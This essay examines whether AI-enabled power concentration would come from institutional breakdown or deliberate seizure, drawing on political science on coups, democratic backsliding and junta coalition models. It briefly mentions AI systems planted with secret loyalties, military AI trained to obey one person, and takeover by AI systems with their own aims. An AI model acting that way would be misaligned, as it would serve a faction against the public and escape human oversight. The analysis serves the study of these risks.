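# Whether AI-enabled power concentration would follow institutional breakdown or deliberate seizure

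## What counts as breakdown and what counts as seizure

Power is concentrated when a few people make the important decisions and nobody else can effectively stop them. Some researchers expect advanced artificial intelligence to make this possible on a larger scale than any earlier technology did, because AI systems could do the work that rulers have always needed other people to do. They disagree about how it would happen. On one account, the limits on powerful people (courts, elections, rival armies, a public that can strike) stop working first, and those who remain at the top then fight until one ruler is left. On the other, a person or group sees that AI makes it possible to take power, then plans a takeover and carries it out.

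Which account is right affects what people should do. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, surveyed the subject in *Extreme power concentration*, written for the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours. In *New 80k problem profile*, the post announcing the survey, she remarked that people often work on measures that help against only one route. In an alignment audit, for example, auditors search an AI model for a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group. If someone has planted such a loyalty in the systems that run an army, an audit could prevent a coup. But Hadshar told 80,000 Hours in an interview that an audit would do little about gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence through changes that nobody directs. She suggests that transparency about who uses which AI capabilities, and with how much computing power, would help in every case.

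It is also unclear when to intervene. Even someone who fears only a deliberate seizure has to choose between guarding against the seizure itself and protecting the institutions whose decline would make it easy. A measure aimed at the wrong people can also backfire. Government oversight of AI companies makes it harder for a company head to seize power, but it may help officials who want power for themselves.

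### Power and the checks on it

Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* treats power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including when others resist. This borrows from the sociologist Max Weber, who wrote of the probability that one actor in a social relationship can carry out his will despite resistance. Power in this sense can differ from de jure power, which is the authority the law gives to an office. De facto power is the ability to settle what actually happens. For example, a president may be commander-in-chief of an army that has stopped obeying, and a party boss who holds no office may choose the ministers.

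Hadshar's picture of a possible future United States depends on this gap. Elections continue, but small groups inside the parties pick the candidates with help from biased AI systems that large technology companies run. The candidates compete to offer the better handouts to a population without jobs, while a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. Citizens still have the legal right to vote, so an observer who looked only at de jure power would see little change.

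Stead and Hobbs call a concentration of power extreme when AI has enabled one actor or a small group to acquire power, that actor or group has used the power to disempower a majority of people, and the result is so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Their examples range from coups to the displacement of wages. The second condition fits seizure better than breakdown because it requires someone to use power against the majority. Workers who lose their wages to automation lose leverage even if no one has used power against them. A definition that doesn't require a culprit, such as the one at the head of this section, is better for comparing routes.

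Checks are whatever limits a power-holder. Hadshar sorts them into formal checks, checks on hard power and soft checks.

- **Formal checks** are the law, the courts and elections. A president loses a vote and has to leave.
- **Checks on hard power** exist because money, arms and labour are spread among many people. Railway workers strike, and the government has to bargain with them.
- **Soft checks** rest on access to true information, and on the fact that truth often persuades better than lies. A newspaper exposes a secret payment and the minister resigns.

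The effect of these restraints today is easy to overstate, since almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, by 80,000 Hours' count. Economic power is still widely dispersed, however. Walmart, the company with the largest revenue, takes in about $680 billion a year, which is about 0.6 per cent of the world's output of about $110 trillion. Even that figure exaggerates Walmart's share, because revenue includes the cost of the goods it resells.

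### Why rulers need other people

Rulers depend on soldiers to march, clerks to collect taxes and engineers to keep the electricity on, and any of them can refuse, stall or leave. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million to run. Hadshar argues from such numbers that the leaders of a large undertaking must persuade the people who carry it out that it is good, or at least tolerable, which limits how extreme it can be.

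Even a coup by a small group of soldiers depends on other people going along with it. Sixty troops deposed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Drawing on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, 80,000 Hours describes a coup as a coordination game. Other units could crush the plotters if they acted together, so the plotters try to prevent this, for instance by making success look certain before anyone knows what is happening. The ten soldiers in Ghana therefore needed the rest of the army to stand aside, and afterwards they needed people to govern with.

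A ruler depends most directly on the ruling coalition, the people whose support he or she needs to stay in power. Stead and Hobbs name military leaders, intelligence services and senior officials, any of whom could challenge the ruler. The head of a company similarly depends on a board and senior executives. Ordinary people have less leverage over the ruler, which comes from their labour, purchases, military service and cooperation with officials.

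An AI workforce (many copies of AI systems doing the work of staff, officials or soldiers) could free a ruler from depending on either the coalition or the public. Hadshar argues that a billionaire who wants more work done today has to find people with the right skills who are willing to do it. Organisations also stop gaining from extra staff beyond a certain size, and the supply of workers grows only as fast as children grow up. By contrast, AI systems could do many kinds of work, coordinate more easily than people and do things that people would refuse to do. More money would buy more computing power to run more copies. Shortages of computing power would slow this down, but Hadshar still expects wealth to turn into labour, and labour into further wealth and power, much faster than today.

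The two dependencies bear on different routes. Losing the dependence on the public fits breakdown, because the public loses its leverage whether or not any ruler wants that. People without jobs cannot strike, and a government that draws its revenue from AI companies has less reason to care whether its citizens prosper. Escaping dependence on the ruling coalition is most useful to someone who plans to seize power, since a general who would have refused an unlawful order can no longer block it if someone else controls the drones nominally under his command.

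All of this depends on whom an AI workforce obeys and how much work it automates. Developers could train it to follow the law instead of a person, which would restore some of the resistance that human soldiers and officials supply. Hadshar said in December 2025 that if AI never advanced beyond the systems of that time, she would expect only moderate concentration, within the historical range. She also accepts that human labour might become more valuable before it becomes less so, because manual work is hard to automate, and that people could use such a period to strengthen their institutions.

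### Concentration as the loss of inherited checks

Hadshar's account of the danger in *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* came partly from exchanges with Nora Ammann, who works at ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. Hadshar warns that Ammann would probably put the details differently. The two also discussed the idea in ForeCast's *Checks, Balances, and Power Concentration (with Rose Hadshar and Nora Ammann)* (2025), where they asked whether "checks and balances" is a better frame than "power concentration".

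Ammann holds that the most important general factor behind the risk is the undermining of the checks that societies have inherited. In Hadshar's version of the argument, power is unequal today and people often abuse it, but these checks limit the abuse. They developed over centuries, among people and organisations that worked at human speed and with human abilities. AI will greatly increase both for some actors, and many of the checks will not hold against them. Power may then become highly concentrated, with nothing to restrain it.

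Hadshar values this frame because it shows that losing one check makes the others easier to remove. Suppose that one company owns most of the AI labour in a country, and that most citizens learn about politics from its AI advisers. A court could still rule against the company, but the ruling would have much less force. The ministry that has to enforce it runs on the company's systems, and the voters who might punish a minister for failing to enforce it hear a version of events that favours the company.

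She also points out that each kind of check can fail with or without a plan:

- Formal checks may fall suddenly to a power grab or gradually to backsliding. They may also lose their force with no one attacking them, if events outrun election cycles or companies become far more capable than governments.
- Hard power would tend to concentrate as automation spreads. Military power could concentrate sooner, if one actor rapidly developed weapons far beyond everyone else's.
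- Soft checks may give way to deliberate interference by powerful people. Competition could wear them down too, if tools of persuasion arrive before people have any defence against them.

This account describes what could fail, but not how much has to fail before a few people are beyond anyone's control. Some forces also work against power concentration. People who hold power now will try to keep it, and 80,000 Hours notes that AI could make government more transparent or make it easier to gather citizens' preferences directly. Hadshar expects power grabs, wealth and the loss of reliable information all to contribute to concentration.

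Her account also shows a problem with the usual question, which treats breakdown and seizure as alternatives. *Institutional breakdown* means that checks stop constraining power-holders, whether or not anyone set out to disable them. *Deliberate seizure* means that identifiable people plan to gain unchecked power and act on the plan. The two can occur together, because breakdown is a condition of the checks and seizure is something people do. Every successful seizure involves a breakdown of some kind, since anyone who seizes unchecked power has by definition got past the checks. But checks can also fail when nobody is trying to take advantage.

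### Four questions inside one

The phrase "breakdown or seizure" therefore runs together several questions, and a given case may get a different answer to each.

Pursuing more power counts as planning a seizure only if the planners intend to reach a position from which nobody can stop them. Nearly every politician wants influence, and nearly every company wants to beat its competitors. Hadshar observes that AI companies are trying to be the first to build AI as capable as people, and that the United States is openly pursuing dominance in AI. These ambitions are not in themselves plans to hold unchecked power.

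How quickly power is concentrated matters in practice, whether or not anyone intended it, because speed determines whether other people have time to notice and respond. A coup may be over in a morning, while weakening a court may take ten years.

Legality may not separate breakdown from seizure, because whoever takes power may also take control of the law. Hadshar describes the line between backsliding and an executive coup as blurry and political. If a president fills a constitutional court with allies and the court then approves the removal of term limits, the president has acted lawfully according to the only body entitled to judge. Advanced AI could add cases that no legislature foresaw. For example, a head of state might break no existing statute by ordering that military AI systems be trained to obey him personally.

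One way to tell breakdown from seizure is to ask whether the checks failed before anyone tried to gain unchecked power, or because someone tried. 80,000 Hours allows for both orders. A power grab over one institution might be an early step, since no single institution today makes all the important decisions, or it might be the last step, after wealth and information had already become concentrated in a few hands. The order is hard to establish even in hindsight, because ambitions change. An executive may build a monopoly for ordinary commercial reasons and only later realise that no government can refuse him anything.

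### Why intent and not speed

Hadshar uses a two-by-two diagram to classify cases by whether humans or AI systems end up with the power, and by whether somebody sought the concentration or it emerged from the way the whole system works. A coup by a company head and a takeover by AI systems with their own aims are at the sought end. Economic change that leaves a few owners of AI in control and gradual disempowerment in favour of AI systems are at the emergent end. She regards both axes as spectra, expects most real cases to contain some of each, and sees little use in enforcing strict boundaries. She is also unsure that one end is worse than the other.

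The diagram is also not her preferred map of the subject. It groups very different dangers together and, on the AI side, hides the possibility that power might shift to a great many AI systems without becoming concentrated. For power in human hands, however, the axis from sought to emergent is useful, and she thinks it matters more than the distinction between sudden and gradual because the two don't always match. An entirely deliberate power grab can proceed by backsliding over many years, and most people could lose their power quite quickly through a race that nobody controls.

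She illustrates this with two of what she calls cartoon examples. In one, a cabal of politicians follows a Machiavellian ten-year plan to turn their country into a dictatorship and then seize power over the rest of the world. She puts this near the sought end. In the other, extremely persuasive AI systems become available before any defence against them, and competing actors fail to agree to withhold them. This is near the emergent end, even if the whole episode takes only a few months.

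By this test, the cabal's plan is seizure from start to finish, even though it is slow and much of it may be legal. Classifying by speed would wrongly group it with the slow decay of institutions. The persuasion race is a less complete example. Each participant deliberately releases a tool to gain an advantage, but none aims at the result, which is enough to place the race where Hadshar does. However, it produces a population that can no longer judge its own interests, which is a breakdown of soft checks but not yet power in the hands of a few. Hadshar describes such a loss as something that would make further concentration much easier, and 80,000 Hours judges that interference with people's understanding would probably not lead to extreme concentration by itself. Something else would have to follow, and it could well be a deliberate seizure.

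Her two cases show that intent and speed are distinct, but not that intent matters more. A reason to think it does is that someone who wants unchecked power hides the attempt and works around each safeguard as it appears, while an economic trend does neither. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar in December 2025, suggested that this makes bad actors more worrying than structural forces. Hadshar hesitantly agreed, and thought a world of powerful people acting strategically was the more likely one. But she wondered whether it might make sense to treat some structural forces as adversaries too, even though they are not agents, and said she was somewhat confused about what the distinction amounts to.

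A commenter on *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* objected to the distinction between emergent and power-seeking cases. The commenter argued that any system that survives has to predict its surroundings and keep its prediction errors low (formally, it performs Bayesian inference and minimises free energy). To do so it must gain control over what happens to it, and seeking power is the same as seeking control over the future. Every surviving system therefore seeks power, including markets and institutions that no single person directs. On this view, the emergent cases also involve power-seeking, by larger and slower agents, and the axis should measure time.

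Hadshar granted that "emergent dynamics" was a woolly phrase and that a better concept probably exists. She did not accept time as the replacement. Time and physical violence both correlate with the distinction she has in mind, but the cabal is slow and mostly peaceful and still belongs at the power-seeking end. She counts a case as power-seeking if it is a good model of events to imagine some actor consciously trying to concentrate power, and as emergent if the better model is that the system as a whole produces the concentration without any actor planning it. The commenter found this clearer and suggested calling the two "planned" and "unplanned".

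The reply is sound, because the objection works only if "power-seeking" is widened to cover everything that lasts. The term would then apply equally to a cabal and a market, so it could not be used to tell them apart. Conscious planning is a more useful criterion because it leaves traces that an investigator could look for, such as orders, meetings and concealed instructions to AI systems. However, Hadshar's test depends on which model fits best, and informed people may disagree about that while the events are still under way.

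### Five kinds of case

The four questions apply to the usual terms for the loss or capture of power. In a *coup*, people inside the state apparatus illegally try to remove the sitting executive. In a *self-coup*, a sitting head of government illegally removes the limits on their own power. *Backsliding* is the step-by-step weakening of democratic checks, usually by an elected executive and often by legal means. In a *factional collapse*, people who share power eliminate one another until one of them rules alone. In *unplanned concentration*, a few people end up with power although nobody intended that result.

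Factional collapse is the hardest case to classify, and the argument about routes depends on it. The factions act deliberately against one another, but their struggle differs from a coup against a constitutional government because, by the time they fight, no court, electorate or outside force can restrain them. Some may be fighting only because they fear a rival will strike first, so the struggle ends in sole rule even though not everyone sought it. Classifying the episode by intent alone would count it as seizure and overlook the earlier failure that made it possible.

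| Kind of case | Intended? | Sudden? | Legal? | Which came first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coup | Yes | Usually: hours or days | No | The plan, though weak checks help it |
| Self-coup | Yes | Often, sometimes after years of backsliding | No | The plan, often with checks already weakened |
| Backsliding | Usually, though the aim may grow along the way | No | Often | Mixed: each weakened check makes the next attempt easier |
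| Factional collapse | Each elimination is; sole rule may not be | Varies | Varies, and the law may no longer bind anyone | Failure of the checks, then the struggle |
| Unplanned concentration | No | Either | Mostly | Failure of the checks; a plan may follow or never exist |

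## How democracies have lost their checks

Political scientists were studying how governments escape limits on their power long before AI became part of the subject. They use "breakdown" more broadly than it is defined above, to mean the end of a democracy by any means, including a military coup. Their work is still the best evidence on whether checks tend to fail by themselves or because somebody attacks them. Three mechanisms recur in it: hostile parties may reach a deadlock that discredits the constitution, an elected leader may dismantle the checks while in office, or a parliament may vote away its own power.

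### Deadlock that discredits the constitution

Juan Linz set out the classic account of deadlock in *The Breakdown of Democratic Regimes* (1978). Deadlock begins when the governing parties cannot agree how to solve a serious problem, such as mass unemployment. Parties that reject the constitution gain votes by blaming it for the failure. Some moderate parties then become what Linz called semi-loyal: they keep to the rules themselves but excuse or bargain with people who break them. Once no majority can govern, the cabinet relies on emergency powers or the army, and parliament looks less necessary each time. Eventually the government can no longer act, and power passes to whoever is ready to take it. Roberts, Bunce and colleagues recall in *Global Challenges to Democracy* that Linz also thought a two-party system would end in self-destruction or civil war if the parties stood as far apart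 as possible and competed by moving away from the centre.

Of the three mechanisms, deadlock is the closest to breakdown without a plan. The extremists may want a dictatorship, but the crisis that helps them also depends on moderates being unable to cooperate to save a constitution they want to keep.

Polarisation also weakens voters as a check. *Polarization versus Democracy* (2019), by the political scientist Milan Svolik, describes experiments in which he and his collaborators asked people in Turkey, Venezuela and the United States to choose between two invented candidates. They randomly gave some candidates an undemocratic proposal, such as closing polling stations in areas that support the other party. Such a proposal reduced a candidate's vote share by up to 35 per cent, but by less when the candidates' policies were far apart or the electorate was sharply divided. In Venezuela in 2016,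 a narrow majority preferred a right-wing candidate who would appoint an independent electoral commission to a left-wing one who would keep the biased commission, but most left-wing respondents chose the left-wing candidate. The candidates were hypothetical, but the results help to explain why people who say they value democracy vote for leaders who weaken it.

### Leaders who take the checks apart

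The political scientist Nancy Bermeo, in *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), calls step-by-step backsliding by an elected leader "executive aggrandizement". Each change is approved by a vote or made by an elected official's lawful decree. Unlike in a coup, the same leader stays in office throughout.

Her main example is Turkey. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party won the 2002 election and two years later changed the penal code to let prosecutors charge journalists for discussing subjects the authorities deemed controversial. In a 2010 referendum, voters approved two dozen constitutional changes, including one that let the president name fourteen of the seventeen judges of the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law gave the justice minister power over appointments to the council that oversees judges, and within six months more than 3,000 judges had lost their posts. The early steps made the later ones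 easier because they left fewer independent judges and journalists to oppose them.

In Ecuador, 82 per cent of voters supported President Rafael Correa's proposal for a constitutional assembly. The assembly then sent Congress into permanent recess and took over its work. By 2013 Correa's party held 73 per cent of the seats in the new legislature, more than the two-thirds it needed to amend the constitution, and in 2015 it abolished presidential term limits.

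Every step in these cases was deliberate, but the leader may not have aimed at unchecked power from the start. Bermeo notes that each of Correa's three elected predecessors had lost office early, and she reads his measures and Erdoğan's partly as defences against the same outcome. She also warns that a bad purpose is hard to prove, since established democracies often change their election and media laws. By contrast, *U.S. Democratic Backsliding in Comparative Perspective* (Carrier and Carothers, 2025) includes antidemocratic intent in its description of executive aggrandizement, so a researcher who uses that description will attribute such intent to the leader in every case.

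Slow change makes resistance difficult, because there is no single outrage to rally against and the opposition is usually weak already. It also leaves time for a reversal. At the end of 2015 Bermeo pointed to Correa's promise not to run again and the supermajority that Venezuela's opposition had just won in the legislature. Correa did leave office in 2017, but Nicolás Maduro kept the presidency in Venezuela and rejected unofficial results that showed he had lost the 2024 election heavily.

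### Parliaments that give up their power

Some parliaments have handed over their authority in a single vote. In *Ruling Oneself Out* (2008), Ermakoff studied the German Reichstag's vote to hand power to Adolf Hitler in March 1933 and the French National Assembly's vote to give Marshal Philippe Pétain full executive, legislative and constitutional powers in July 1940. He proposes that such votes result from what he calls collective alignment, in which members who are unsure what to do look to their colleagues for guidance. He considers the usual explanations, which are threats, miscalculation and sympathy for the dictator's ideas, incomplete or misleading.

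Suppose a deputy would vote no if a hundred others did, but not alone. He has to guess how they will vote. If his party's leaders say nothing, he takes their silence as a sign that they will give in, and the next deputy interprets his silence the same way. A chamber could therefore vote yes even if most of its members would have preferred to vote no. Soldiers face the same coordination problem during a coup.

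Deputies who watch one another and act alike could just as easily refuse to hand over power as agree to, so their conformity does not determine which way the group goes. Threats and party leaders' bargains may still decide the direction, even if they do not explain each vote. Someone also has to ask for the power, so a vote to hand it over usually involves both one side's plan to take it and the other side's failure to resist.

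The outcome of handing over power also depends on what the recipient does with it. The online encyclopedia Politika lists the French vote of 2 June 1958, which gave Charles de Gaulle a mandate to write a new constitution, alongside the votes of 1933 and 1940. The 1958 vote ended the Fourth Republic, but the Fifth Republic that followed was a democracy.

### Germany from January to August 1933

All three mechanisms worked together in Germany, beginning with deadlock. The democratic parties had been unable to hold a majority together before 1932, and since 1930 chancellors had ruled through emergency decrees signed by President Paul von Hindenburg. After both elections of 1932, the Nazis and the Communists together held more than half the seats in the Reichstag, and neither would support a government of the democratic parties. Both wanted the republic to fail, but they were enemies and had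 no common plan.

On 30 January 1933 President Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor. The former chancellor Franz von Papen and his conservative allies wanted an authoritarian government backed by Hitler's voters, and they expected to control him because the cabinet contained only two other Nazis. Hitler intended to rule without them or the Reichstag. He obtained new elections, and after fire gutted the Reichstag building on 27 February, Hindenburg signed a decree that suspended civil liberties and allowed the central government to take over the federal states. Police and Nazi stormtroopers arrested thousands of opponents during the campaign, but the Nazis still won only 43.9 per cent of the vote.

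Hitler used lawful office to remove its limits, as in executive aggrandizement. But he did it in weeks and with open violence, whereas Erdoğan took more than a decade.

The Reichstag then surrendered its own power on 23 March, when it voted by 444 to 94 to let the cabinet make laws, including laws that departed from the constitution. Only the Social Democrats voted against. The Communist deputies were in custody, in hiding or abroad, and stormtroopers stood in the hall. Ermakoff concentrates on the Catholic Centre Party, whose deputies had not planned a dictatorship but helped to legalise one by voting in favour.

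The remaining organisations fell quickly. Union leaders urged their members to join the government's May Day celebrations, and on 2 May stormtroopers occupied the union offices. The government banned the Social Democrats in June, and the Centre Party dissolved itself in early July. On 14 July a law made the Nazi party the only legal one. By August the main remaining checks on Hitler were the president, who could still dismiss him, and the army.

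Hitler deliberately seized power, since he wanted unchecked power and acted to get it, but the seizure followed an institutional breakdown, because parliament had stopped working as a check before he took office. The case shows that someone who plans to seize power can succeed with a minority of the vote if other people have already disabled the institutions or will not defend them. It does not show how common this is, and *Why Democracies Survive* warns that Nazi Germany and Fascist Italy are notorious because they were exceptional.

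### How often democracies fall, and to whom

The most useful count of how democracies break down is in *The hunt for stable democracy* (Svolik, 2014), which covers 90 breakdowns between 1789 and 2008. Military coups ended 55 democracies (61 per cent) and executive takeovers ended 27 (30 per cent). Six fell during civil wars and two in popular uprisings. Svolik classes Germany under Hitler as an executive takeover. So in 82 of the 90 cases, identifiable people inside the state took power or refused to give it up. This favours deliberate seizure, but less strongly than it may appear, because the categories describe how each democracy ended, not how weak its checks were beforehand.

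Svolik (2014), in *Which Democracies Will Last?*, also asked whether democracies become safer with age. He used a statistical model to look for an age at which the risk of breakdown drops and stays low. For coups he found one at about two decades, when the yearly risk falls from 1 in 33 to 1 in 200. At those rates, a new democracy would have about a 46 per cent chance of falling to a coup within twenty years, and an established one about 10 per cent. He found no such drop for takeovers by incumbents.

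For his later count, in *Polarization versus Democracy*, Svolik classified the 197 occasions between 1973 and 2018 on which Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights, downgraded a country from Free or Partly Free. This is a looser measure, because some downgrades, such as Hungary's move from Free to Partly Free in 2019, are much less serious than the end of a democracy. Executive takeovers account for 88 of the 197 and coups for 46. Since the 2000s, takeovers have made up four out of every five breakdowns.

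Another 35 downgrades are closer to unplanned institutional breakdown. Political instability had weakened the state's authority in 21 of them, and a civil conflict had escalated in the other 14. Svolik does not regard these as democratic breakdowns. They show that power may disperse rather than concentrate when institutions fail and nobody captures them.

Coups against democracies became much rarer after the 1960s. In Bermeo's figures for 1950 to 2014, the chance that a democracy would face a coup attempt reached a thirty-year low after 1995, and the chance of a successful one was close to zero in the early 2000s. Self-coups by elected leaders declined too. Coup leaders also became more likely to promise early elections, which they did in 35 per cent of successful coups before 1990 and 85 per cent afterwards. Bermeo attributes much of this to foreign governments, which now tend to cut off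 aid after a coup. If she is right, people who want power choose their method according to the penalties they expect, and coups could become more common again if those penalties weakened.

Some evidence supports that caution. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, which covers more than 2,000 regimes of every kind from 1789 to 2016, also finds that regimes most often end through coups and changes guided by the incumbent. But the frequency of both has moved in cycles, with no steady trend. Bermeo herself saw a slight rise in coups around the time she was writing, and several countries in the Sahel have had coups since.

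V-Dem, a project at the University of Gothenburg, asks thousands of experts to rate the political institutions of almost every country. Its latest report, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. The number of countries where democracy was declining rose from 12 in 2005 to 44 in 2025, while the number where it was improving fell from 27 to 18. Governments censored the media in 32 of those 44 countries and repressed civil society in 30, so most of the declines involved deliberate acts by people in power.

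The size of the decline depends on how one measures it. Democracy has fallen to its 1995 level when averaged across countries, but to its 1978 level when averaged across people, because declines in populous countries such as India then count for more. Roberts and colleagues report a more basic objection from Andrew Little and Anne Meng, who suspect that the experts who rate countries may have changed their standards over time. Treisman (2023), in *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?*, found that the share of countries that are democracies was still close to its peak and that the recent rate of decline was not unusual by historical standards. His article predates the sharp fall that V-Dem records for the United States in 2025.

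### Whether wealth protects a democracy

Treisman's confidence rests partly on a well-known finding by Adam Przeworski and his colleagues that no democracy had fallen in a country with a higher income per head than Argentina had in 1975, about $6,000 in 1985 dollars. Przeworski argues that people in a rich country can lose an election and still live well, so they would risk more by fighting the result than they could gain. He used this pattern to estimate the odds of a breakdown in the United States at 1 in 1.8 million in any year.

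Other models estimate a much higher risk. One, described on Good Authority, a website where political scientists write for the public, put the American risk in 2016 at just under 1 in 3,000 a year, roughly 600 times Przeworski's figure. It put Germany's risk in 1932 at 78 times the American one, but that is still less than 3 per cent. Someone using this model in 1932 would have expected German democracy to survive the following year, and it collapsed, so a low estimate is weak reassurance about any one country.

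Turkey was well above the income threshold when Freedom House changed its rating to Not Free in 2018, so it is a clear exception if one accepts that rating. Hungary and Poland were richer still when their governments began to weaken the courts. Roberts and colleagues accept that breakdown remains rare in affluent societies, but they doubt that prosperity makes a country immune. They argue that the conditions that stabilised Western democracies after 1945 may not last, now that wealth is more concentrated and many people's livelihoods are less secure. *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century* (Rau and Stokes, 2024) also links erosion to unequal incomes. A high average income may therefore make a democracy more stable, while a wide spread of incomes may make it less so.

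### Who erodes democracy now

In *Pathways of Democratic Backsliding, Resistance, and (Partial) Recoveries*, Riedl, McCoy and colleagues compare 15 countries and find three routes to an executive with too much power. The leader may control parliament through a disciplined party, appeal directly to voters in referendums, or bypass parliament. The first route is the most common in their sample, with six cases, including India, Hungary and Turkey. The researchers picked countries to illustrate different routes and outcomes, so these numbers don't show how often each route occurs worldwide.

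The fourth route, elite collusion, need not end in one-person rule. Groups of politicians and other powerful people share offices and profits while citizens lose their rights. In Peru since 2016, Congress has led the attack on other institutions while one president after another has lost office. In Guatemala between 2017 and 2024, prosecutors and judges led the attack, with support from business and criminal networks. In both countries, the aim was often to protect corruption from investigation rather than to empower a single ruler. These cases count against the assumption that one person will end up in charge once checks fail, though such a coalition may be small enough that power is still concentrated.

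The United States fits the pattern of executive aggrandizement in some respects. Carrier and Carothers compared the first seven months of Donald Trump's second term with events in seven other countries. They describe an effort to control the executive branch, dominate Congress, the courts and the states, and weaken opposition in society. Trump dismissed seventeen inspectors general, the officials who investigate misconduct inside federal agencies. By July 2025, plaintiffs had accused the administration of defying the courts in about a third of the more than 160 cases that had received a substantive ruling.

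They judge the American process faster than most of the others but less severe so far, because it has not produced the lasting institutional changes seen in Hungary or Turkey. They leave open how much further it will go and note that other scholars expect the courts and the federal system to hold. Nord and colleagues are more pessimistic. They no longer class the United States as a liberal democracy, and their measure of legislative constraints on the executive fell by a third in 2025. But they rate the country's elections as largely unaffected.

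Congress appears to be giving up power without voting to do so. Carrier and Carothers write that Congress has let the administration sideline it, for instance by withholding money that Congress had already appropriated. The plan is the administration's, but its progress depends partly on legislators not objecting when they could.

### How far the record applies to AI

The leading AI companies are mostly in the United States, an old and rich democracy. Age and wealth seem to protect a democracy better against military coups than against power grabs by its elected leaders, so someone who wanted to use AI to gain unchecked power there might have the best chance starting from lawful office.

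History also gives less reason to hope that the people a ruler depends on will refuse to take part. Germany's Centre Party could have opposed the Enabling Act in 1933 but voted for it. Replacing such people with AI would remove a check that has often failed, so the loss would be smaller than it first appears. It would still be serious, because some coups have collapsed when soldiers refused to join them.

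Reversals are harder to extrapolate. Where voters and protesters have pushed a leader back, he still needed their votes, taxes or work. None of these datasets includes a government that could run a country without its people, so they cannot show whether erosion would still be reversible under one. Przeworski's threshold is also hard to extrapolate. If AI made a country much richer but most of the income went to the owners of the machines, average income would rise without giving ordinary citizens the security that, on his explanation, makes them and their parties accept electoral defeat.

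Power concentration that nobody planned might not appear in the data. If a company gradually came to run most of a country while elections continued, Svolik would have no coup or takeover to count, and Freedom House might leave the country's rating unchanged.

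## Why rival factions may end in one ruler: three formal models

When no court or electorate can restrain a group of powerful people, they may still restrain one another, but the economist Gordon Tullock thought this would not last. He argued that a junta, a small group (often of officers) that rules together, would tend to shrink to one man over time, because members who plot and fail lose their places, while a plotter who succeeds removes his rivals. In *Do Juntas Lead to Personal Rule?*, the economists Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin quote this argument and point out that it assumes there are no rules for an orderly transfer of power and nothing to stop some members from eliminating others.

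Factional collapse also happens after the outside checks have failed, so formal models of the struggle concern what follows a breakdown, not what causes it. They make it possible to test whether Tullock's last step, from a few rulers to one, has to happen.

### Coalitions that hold because smaller ones would not

Acemoglu and his co-authors had already modeled such a group, first in *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006) and then in the published version, *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008). Each member has a fixed amount of power, such as the number of soldiers he commands. A *winning coalition* is a set of members who together hold more than half of the group's power. They can expel everyone else, and those expelled lose their power and cannot return. Each member most wants to stay in the ruling group. Among the groups that would include him, he prefers the one with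 the least total power, because his share of the spoils is then larger.

No promise is binding, because no court is left to enforce it. Two members may agree to expel a third and share power afterwards, but the stronger will then hold more than half of the remaining power and can expel the weaker. If the weaker one foresees this, he will refuse to join the plot.

A coalition is *self-enforcing* if no smaller coalition inside it is both winning and self-enforcing. Because the definition refers to itself, one applies it first to a single person, who is self-enforcing because he has nobody to expel. A pair is self-enforcing only if the two are exactly equally strong, because otherwise the stronger one can rule alone. Once the pairs are settled, one can check the trios, then larger coalitions.

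If a police chief has 3 units of power, an admiral 4 and a general 5, a winning coalition needs more than 6 of the 12 units. Any two of them could remove the third, but the stronger of the two could then remove the weaker. Expecting this, the weaker one would refuse to join the plot, so all three stay in power.

Adding a party leader with a power of 10 raises the total to 22, so a winning coalition needs more than 11. The police chief, the admiral and the general have 12 between them and already know that they can hold together, so they expel the party leader, although he is by far the strongest member. Any two of them could join him instead, but he would then have more than half of that coalition's power and could expel them both.

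If the general's power in the original trio rises from 5 to 8, the total becomes 15 and he has more than half of it. He then expels the other two and rules alone.

| Powers in the group | Needed to win | Who rules |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | More than 6 | All three |
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | More than 11 | 3, 4 and 5 |
| 3, 4, 8 | More than 7.5 | 8 alone |
| 3, 4, 8, 10 | More than 12.5 | 3, 8 and 10 |

The last line shows that whether someone can rule alone depends on who else is present. The general, with 8, would rule alone if he faced only the police chief and the admiral, but the party leader, with 10, prevents this. The general and the party leader need a third person so that neither holds half or more of the group's power, and they choose the police chief over the admiral because he will take a smaller share.

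Larger groups follow the same logic. Suppose the members are almost equal in power. A group of four is unstable because three members can expel the fourth and then remain stable. Groups of five and six also shrink to three. A group of seven is stable, however, because it would take at least four members to expel the rest, and no group of four, five or six would last. Under majority rule, the stable sizes for nearly equal members are 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that juntas of three should be more common than juntas of two.

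So Tullock's process can stop well before only one person is left. In the majority version of the model, someone ends up as sole ruler only if he starts with more than half of the group's power. Otherwise, members refuse to take part in a purge that would leave them exposed to the next one.

A stricter rule for expulsion may not protect the weak. If plotters needed more than two-thirds of the power, the admiral and the general could still expel the police chief, since they have 9 out of 12. But the general, with 5 out of the remaining 9, could no longer expel the admiral. The admiral could therefore safely help expel the police chief, who would lose the protection he had under simple majority rule.

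These results depend on members knowing one another's strength and thinking several steps ahead. A police chief who overestimates his own forces might join a fatal plot. The model also assumes that a member's power disappears when he is ousted, whereas a real general might take over a rival's troops. Most importantly for the question of sole rule, it treats each person's power as fixed. In the original trio, the general's power could grow from 5 to almost 7 without changing who rules, but just above 7 he could rule alone.

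### How a ruler outgrows his allies

In *Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes*, Svolik (2009) studied how a ruler might cross such a line. In the model, a dictator governs with a ruling coalition in a country where political influence depends on a credible threat of violence. He can use his position to gain power at the coalition's expense, and its members can try to deter him by threatening a coup.

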